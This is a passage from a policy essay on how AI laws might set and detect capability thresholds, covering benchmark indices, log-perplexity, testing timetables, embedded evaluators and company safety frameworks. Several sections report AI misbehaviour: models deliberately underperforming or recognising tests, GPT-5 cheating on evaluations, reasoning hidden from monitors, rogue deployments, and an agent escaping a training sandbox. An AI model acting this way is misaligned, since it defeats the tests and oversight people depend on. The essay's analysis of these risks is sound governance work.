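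Tests like these can give little warning if they score only complete success, because steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in the result. Suppose an attack takes ten independent steps, and the model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes the attack in 11 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it completes the attack in 35 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent, in 60 percent.

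This may explain part of a long-running disagreement about whether AI abilities appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero at arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, when performance jumped. Sceptics reply that all-or-nothing scoring produces such jumps. They may be right, but a network's owner cares whether the whole attack works. Drafters who want a margin of early warning would do better to tie the trigger to the separate steps of an attack, where progress shows sooner.

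A capability threshold is the most direct trigger available, but it comes late because the developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, although testers can try unfinished versions during training. Tests can also give wrong results, for example when a model deliberately does badly.

### Combined indices

A threshold on any single benchmark soon stops distinguishing between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly every new model gets nearly everything right. To address this, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

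Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows item response theory from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who sat different exams. The usual formula gives a model with ability C an expected score of 1/(1 + e<sup>−a(C−D)</sup>) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of one half. Software fits C, D and a to all the known results together. When an old benchmark saturates, harder ones run on some of the same models can extend the scale.

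Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 147 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at almost 159. These scores are uncertain enough to matter for a trigger. If a law had set its threshold at 155, GPT-5.2 Pro would have crossed it in December 2025 by its central estimate of 155.07, but its range ran from 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February, and its range also began below 155. GPT-5.4 Pro, which came twelve weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro, was the first OpenAI model whose whole range was above 155. A developer could have disputed the crossing during those twelve weeks unless the law specified whether the central estimate or the bottom of the range counts.

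Epoch AI doesn't score a model until it has results from at least four benchmarks. It also warns that developers can make their models look better than they are by training for particular benchmarks. Inflated scores are less worrying for a regulator than deflated ones, because they make a duty start early. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have to make its model look worse. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that this would be bad for the developer, because either the product really gets worse and customers notice, or the company lies about it and an auditor may find out.

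An index based on released models also lags behind the models companies have internally. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, on which its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. An unreleased model from November scored 186.3, and that 6.9-point gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A regulator relying on public scores would not have known about the unreleased model.

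The larger drawback is that a general index doesn't measure any particular danger. One model may reach 155 through its mathematics scores and another through its hacking scores. The AI Futures Project suggests weighting such an index towards risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and keeping some of its tests private. This would tie the index more closely to danger but leave fewer suitable benchmarks to combine.

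### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different kind of measure, one that applies before most of these tests are possible. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. At each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the score is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.6 would score 0.51.

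Pachocki argues that predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and that the other techniques in AI development mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. If so, a measure of how well a model compresses text summarises much of its intelligence. This measure also doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, it may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and a developer can take it before reinforcement learning begins.

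Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the current models. He associates original work in mathematics with a score of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities at roughly 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Another improvement of about that size would bring the score to roughly 0.70, the top of his range.

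The range is a guess from past experience. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a largely favourable commentary, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore guard against abilities that nobody has yet identified, which could be the main argument for or against it.

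Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a trigger. When better algorithms let a developer pretrain an equally good model with fewer operations, the model's perplexity stays the same, so a perplexity threshold still covers it. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made this point in the same commentary, and METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

It does much worse with progress made after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published scores with Anthropic's index, and 机器之心 reports the results:

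| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same perplexity, but o1 went through far more reinforcement learning and scores 15 points higher. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have almost identical perplexity, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5. In the other direction, METR found that OpenAI's perplexity had been improving four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration on the ECI.

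Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a perplexity limit would miss. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's ECI from its perplexity and release date. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 ECI points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points gained by the best open models overall. He concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A trigger set at a fixed perplexity and left unchanged for two years would let through models about 14 points stronger than those it first allowed, which is roughly a year's progress for the best open models. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' models. A cap might miss more there, since companies would put more effort into everything it doesn't cover.

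Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's prediction errors over a passage add up to 200. The score is 0.8 if the software splits the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.0 if it uses 200 longer ones, though the model has predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

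The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measured its scores on its own code and acknowledges that it had little text its models hadn't trained on. Anthropic's scores run from 0.313 for the first Claude down to 0.225 for its November model, but nobody can compare them with OpenAI's. Ivanov's result changed little whether he used code, web pages or a mixture, which is encouraging. A shared limit would still need a shared text that no developer had trained on, probably one that the regulator keeps secret and replaces regularly.

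A company could also make its model's perplexity worse on purpose. Kaplan lists several ways to do this without harming the finished product, such as changing how training winds down or training the model partly on a different objective. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the company would lose almost nothing by raising it.

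Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Mistakes in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores, and in Anthropic's experience, stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more reliably. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models and the largest also showed the most signs of knowing that it was in a test. OpenAI worries instead that a model with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, so that monitors see less of it. Kaplan answers that the AI systems that monitor other models can improve at the same time.

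Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning, alongside an index of finished models and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

### The company instead of the model

Compute, test results and perplexity all measure a single model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should regulate large frontier developers as companies. They thought much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its weights and research secrets and what it does with unreleased models. They also thought training compute was becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. A trigger such as annual spending on AI research would cover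 the few companies able to build frontier models, but not universities or small firms.

Anthropic's disclosure supports a spending rule, which would still cover the company if every new Claude model were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. SB 53 mixes the two approaches. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Because both conditions must be met, a developer that stays below the compute threshold avoids those duties regardless of its revenue. California's newer SB 27 also has two conditions, but its compute threshold is ten times lower.

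Company size is an unreliable trigger. A small firm could make an algorithmic breakthrough or fine-tune a powerful model whose weights someone else has published, while a large company might spend $1 billion on AI for advertising without developing anything close to a frontier model. Spending also does not show when a danger arrives, because a company can pass the threshold years before or after its models become dangerous. It works better for deciding which companies must report and submit to tests than for deciding when a new stage should start.

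How a company divides its compute may be more informative than how much it uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose this division and that an independent auditor check it. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

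Deciding what counts as capabilities research is difficult because a company has a strong incentive to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting all of a company's work would be simple and impossible to evade. They prefer a narrower definition that lets companies keep using compute for safety research and for serving outside customers, and they count doubtful cases as capabilities research.

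### Estimated risk

The AI Futures Project regards all these quantities as stand-ins for the one that matters, the chance of catastrophe. Under its ideal rule, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. The group arrives at roughly that figure by assuming that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that three companies under careful regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. The group notes that this is high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

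Such a rule would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for going slower, which a trigger based on compute or an index can't do. But a duty that starts automatically needs a number that is harder to dispute. This one would be a judgement, and competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

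### Compute first, tests second

| Quantity | When a regulator can know it | Ease of checking | Link to risk | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate before training, total afterwards | Good, from chips and running time | Weak, and weaker each year | Moderate: efficient methods, or operations the law doesn't count |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | During and after training | Difficult and slow | Strong for the ability tested | Moderate: weak testing or deliberate underperformance |
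| Combined index | After training, once several results exist | Fair, if assessors can reach internal models | Moderate, not specific to one danger | Fairly hard without harming the product |
| Log-perplexity | During and after pretraining | Fair, with a shared secret text | Moderate, but misses later training | Easy and cheap |
| Company size or spending | Any time, from accounts | Good | Indirect | Moderate: splitting or relabelling |
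| Estimated risk | Any time, with inside access | Poor | Closest in principle | Moderate: pressure on assessors |

No quantity in the table does well on every criterion, but compute and tests have different weaknesses, so many proposals use both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and having a way to update the threshold. Suppose developers release 200 sizeable models in a year and a full set of tests costs $2 million per model. Testing all of them would cost $400 million and require more specialists than exist. If 20 of the models are above the compute threshold and only those are tested, the cost falls to $40 million, and small developers only need to know how much compute they have used.

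A harmless model above the compute line goes through one unnecessary round of tests, but a dangerous model below it gets none, and nobody finds out that the filter failed until something goes wrong. This is a good reason to set the line low. A line at 10<sup>26</sup> would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. Anthropic's 10<sup>25</sup> would cover more of them, though not necessarily for long. Adding a company condition, so that meeting either condition triggers testing, would cover many of the frontier models that the compute line misses, because the largest developers would have to submit every new frontier model however efficiently they had trained it.

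Under a rule like that, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would notify the regulator before training, when the formula gives 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At the end of pretraining, it would report the model's perplexity. An unexpectedly low score would be a reason to begin the weapons and hacking tests early, but the tests would be required even if the score was high. They would come after reinforcement learning, and whether the expensive duties begin would depend only on their results.

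## How a crossing is detected and who declares it

Detecting that a model has crossed a compute threshold takes little more than a calculation and a notice. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. In that case, the developer must wait six months and have new reasons before asking for a reassessment.

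A capability threshold takes longer because nobody can calculate in advance what a model will be able to do. For a training run of 100 days, a law might set this timetable:

| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days before training | The developer reports the planned compute and dates, and the testers reserve staff |
| Early tests | Days 25, 50 and 75 | Testers run short tests on saved copies of the unfinished model |
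| Full tests | Within 30 days of the end of training | Testers run every test on the finished model |
| Report | 10 days later | Testers publish the scores, the likely error and the conditions of the test |
| Decision | 5 days later | The deciding body declares whether the model has crossed the threshold |
| Appeal | Within 30 days of the decision | The duty applies while the appeal continues |

The early tests are the least reliable, because an unfinished model follows instructions badly and may fail tasks it will manage easily after further training. A low score on day 50 therefore proves very little, but a high one gives the developer at least 50 days to get its security ready.

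The report has to record how the testers ran the model and what it scored. According to Bello's *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (2026), researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Results can also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a law specifies a score but no harness, the developer and the regulator can run different tests and correctly report different results.

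### Early-warning margins

A model can score differently on two runs of the same test because its answers vary and the testers may sample different tasks. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. A model's true score is its average over a great many runs. Suppose danger begins at a true score of 50 and the standard error is 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at A misses a model with true score T with probability Φ((A − T)/5), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

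| True score | Chance of an alarm set at 50 | Chance of an alarm set at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1% | 21% |
| 42 | 5% | 50% |
| 46 | 21% | 79% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 54 | 79% | 99% |

An alarm at 50 misses half the models that are exactly at the danger level. Moving it to 42 cuts the misses to about 5 percent, but it then flags half the models whose true score is 42 and a fifth of those at 38. The developers of those models pay for safeguards that the models don't yet need. If models also gain two points a month and are tested every three months, the alarm has to drop another six points, to 36.

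Averaging four independent runs halves the standard error to 2.5, so drafters can set the alarm at 46 instead of 42 and still miss only about 5 percent of models at the danger level. But if the testers' tools are poor, a model that could score 50 for a skilled attacker might average only 44 for them. A single run with the alarm at 42 would miss 34 percent of such models, while the four-run average with the alarm at 46 would miss 79 percent. Repeating the test reduces random error but not this shortfall, so drafters who use the extra precision to narrow the margin can end up missing more dangerous models.

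Appeals can also make it easier for a dangerous model to pass by luck. With the alarm set at 42, a model at the danger level has about a one in twenty chance of passing any single test by luck. If the developer can demand five retests and keep the best result, that chance rises to about one in four. An appeal body should therefore average all the results, including the original one.

Some companies already use margins. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

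In 2026 Anthropic came close to a disputed crossing over how much AI was speeding up its research. A document it published in August said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might well have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

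No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR also estimated a related quantity, finding that Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis. A law that set its threshold at 2 would have to specify which of these numbers counts. The upper end of the interval is the better choice for an early-warning threshold, which is meant to err on the side of triggering too soon.

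### When tests can't rule out danger

Companies have sometimes treated a threshold as reached because they couldn't show otherwise. Bengio and colleagues report that several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before determining whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which it classed as high-capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

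This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when the safeguards are affordable. Filters on biology questions, for example, annoy some legitimate researchers, but the company can still sell the model. A developer would resist a duty to stop training much more strongly, and a regulator might hesitate to impose one when a test had only failed to show that the model was safe.

The approach also stops distinguishing between models once their abilities exceed what the tests can measure. METR estimates the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes at least half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned, as Bello notes, that its current tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, METR could not have ruled out a crossing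 for that model or any stronger one. The duty would then apply to every new frontier model, which a compute threshold could have achieved with less work.

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. Bello recounts that Anthropic at first promised stronger precautions for any model able to "significantly help" particular kinds of people make and use chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met that wording on a very literal reading, though it thought the model fell short of the risk the wording was meant to cover. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, and a badly worded threshold needs correcting, but the company that would have had to take the precautions made the correction itself, just after its model had met the old wording. A statute could allow the same correction but keep the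 old threshold in force until someone other than the developer approves the new one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently during the test and perform below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that more models can tell the two apart and that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

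Suppose the alarm at 42 catches 95 percent of models at the danger level when they perform at full ability, but one dangerous model in five deliberately scores low. The alarm then misses that 20 percent plus 5 percent of the other 80 percent, for a total of 24 percent of dangerous models. Widening the margin doesn't help much, because a model that deliberately scores low can also score below the new alarm level.

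Testers can look for signs of underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results might mislead. These checks are useful, but they depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters and on the company answering accurately. METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

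A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, so a regime that relies on test results can safely impose a duty after a high score but should be much slower to lift one after a low score. It also needs evidence from ordinary use, because a model that finds serious flaws in its developer's own software every week shouldn't be considered incapable of hacking just because it failed a hacking test.

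### Who could decide

The developer knows the most about its model, and today it usually declares whether the model has crossed a milestone. For example, the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the company's critical levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026). These self-assessments can be weakly argued. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

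A private tester has no product to sell, but somebody has to pay it. METR takes donations, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also accepts free model access and computing credit from the companies it studies. A licensing scheme would need many more testers, most of them presumably charging fees. If each developer chose and paid its own tester, testers would compete partly on leniency, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The regulator could avoid this by collecting a levy from all developers and assigning the testers itself.

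The American government institute is poorly equipped for the job. Congress gave what was then the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024. It has since been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, within the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House wanted a model released, or a disfavoured company held back, it could then influence the declaration.

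CAISSI still does technical work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale AI produced with the institute. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a frontier developer has a large stake in a company that writes tests for the government. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in June, that would establish the institute in law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

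Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with a budget of roughly £66 million a year in 2025. It has tested American companies' models before release, but under voluntary agreements, and it belongs to a government department that also wants AI investment. Without new legislation, neither institute could declare a crossing that binds a developer. Secrecy is another obstacle in the United States. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has met the framework.

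No international body is yet responsible for detecting or declaring a crossing. Leaders and officials from 29 countries, along with the European Commission, have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Bello objects that states can't act together unless they have agreed on how to define a threshold and know that a model has crossed it. Giving inspectors rights of entry would require a treaty.

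| Who decides | Independence | Access | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | Ample |
| Private tester, such as METR | Moderate: donations, but free credit and access from developers | Broad while the developer permits it | About $71 million in commitments raised over six months |
| US institute | Weak while staff report to the White House | Voluntary | Tiny staff; up to $10 million in 2024 |
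| UK institute | Moderate: within a government department | Voluntary | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| International body | Potentially strong | None yet | None yet |

One body can test for a crossing and another can declare it. Private testers could run the tests and send the scores to a government agency, which would apply a published formula and sign the declaration. The agency would need fewer specialists, who are scarce, and its officials would have less room to distort the result. They would still need enough expertise to notice a bad test.

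### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside assessors continuous access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November he had included the use of embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

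Anthropic adopted the proposal voluntarily. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work and that the company was also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's criteria for independence include having no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. The METR employees depend on Anthropic operationally to some degree because they use its offices and equipment, though it's hard to see how they could otherwise get this access without new security risks.

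The White House supports something similar. In September, six AI companies signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which has provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with independent external auditors "or" evaluators, so a company could presumably satisfy it with a periodic audit, without embedding anyone. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

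A release test examines one finished model for a few days or weeks. People inside the company can also examine failed training runs, staff reports of odd behaviour, internal usage and how the company divides its compute. They can compare what a model does in a test with what it does for employees, which gives some protection against a model that deliberately underperforms when tested. For its study of Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing credit.

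METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic has no veto over findings, but it decides whether a passage falls within the agreed categories of sensitive information. A law could solve part of this problem by requiring that the regulator receive the unredacted version, since the regulator needs the evidence more than the public does.

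In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Those ties would trouble a financial auditor, but they haven't made METR a mouthpiece, since it later published a less comfortable account of the July models than Anthropic had given. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's role after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

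Embedding also gives attackers another possible place to steal secrets from. METR (2026) reported two security near-misses this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A model can do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. Embedded evaluators can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised or used the compute it declared. On loss of control, they can currently offer only an informed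 opinion, and a trigger that depends on that opinion will be easy to contest.

### Unreleased models

Tests that begin only when a company applies to release a model miss what happens before then. Employees may already rely on the model, thieves may have stolen its weights, and its agents may have acted on systems outside the company. METR argued in January 2025 that this made testing before public release an inadequate framework. Bengio and co-authors warn in a September 2026 paper, which Bello cites, that systems that automate AI research are used inside companies first, so outsiders could miss the automation.

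Outsiders now often learn about unreleased models when the developer has something to announce. On 6 October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematics manuscripts that it had produced with an unreleased model. Governments have sometimes chosen not to examine such models. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final rules exempted them.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessing each company's internal agents over a set period, whether or not a release was due. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Answering this requires evidence about the company's safeguards as well as the model's abilities, because a capable agent may have no opportunity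 if it is closely watched.

Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. A test at release would find a dangerous model six months after use began. Assessments every three months would find it after six weeks on average and three months at most, provided the company showed the assessors every model in use. Embedded evaluators could find it even sooner, because they might hear about the model on its first day.

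A law would have to define internal use so that a company couldn't avoid required testing by calling that use an experiment. One workable trigger would be the first time anyone outside the team that trained the model gives it real work, or the first time it can act on live company systems, whichever comes first. Running the model in a sealed test environment or storing it on a disk would not trigger the testing requirement. Thieves could still steal a stored model, so the duty to protect the weights would have to start sooner.

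## What a developer must do at each stage

A law can require a developer to guard a model's weights early, before anyone has used the model, because doing so doesn't interrupt the developer's work. Halting development is far more disruptive, and most proposals require it only at late milestones or in emergencies. Several other duties are less disruptive than a halt but more disruptive than guarding weights.

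| Duty | What the developer must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security | Protect weights and research secrets against more capable thieves | Carry on as before |
| Safeguards before release | Show that filters, monitoring and access limits work | Train the model and use it internally |
| Safety case before training continues | Argue from evidence that the next part of the run is safe | Use finished models and run smaller experiments |
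| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Sell the model and do research with older ones |
| Cap | Stay under a limit on capability, research compute or risk | Anything below the limit |
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models | Sell the models it already has |

The order is only rough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The highest level could take years to build, and most companies would much rather accept a two-week waiting period.

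### Company safety frameworks

The leading developers have already imposed some of these duties on themselves. Each company's safety framework lists abilities that would concern the company and describes what it would do if a model had them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they plan to respond quite differently if a model reaches it.

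In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, meeting the threshold mainly requires Anthropic to publish a risk report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to hold back training or release until specified safeguards were ready. The rewrite turned many of the heavier measures into recommendations for the whole industry, because Anthropic thought that stopping alone could let less careful companies lead AI development.

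The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a stronger response, but at a much higher capability level. A model is "Critical" for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The speed test would trigger the halt late, since a company working at that pace for three months would already have produced about three new generations.

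The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a critical level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. For such a model, Google recommends security at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers. Google also reviews a safety case before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company.

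Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent. One is a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help at any step. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it and limit access to a small number of experts.

These promises bind the companies only loosely, since each company judges its own models and can rewrite its thresholds. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

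California's SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it lets each company set its own thresholds and change them, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum fine is also small for the largest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $1 million about every five minutes in July.

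### Coordinated pausing

A company that stops after finding a danger loses ground to rivals that didn't look for one. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to remove this penalty in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
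3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme differs from a company framework mainly at step 3, where one company's dangerous result stops its competitors as well. A developer that reports such a result therefore does not fall behind them. But a careless company can halt a careful one, and a company that is already behind may welcome a pause. An independent tester would have to confirm the result before the other companies stopped.

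Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to run the scheme: public pressure on each developer, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and a law. They warned that a private agreement could break competition law, since companies that jointly decide to withhold products can look like a cartel. A law would solve this problem and also cover developers that refuse to sign.

OpenAI carried out the first two steps alone in September 2026. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and no rule obliged anyone else to join it.

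### Safety cases before training continues

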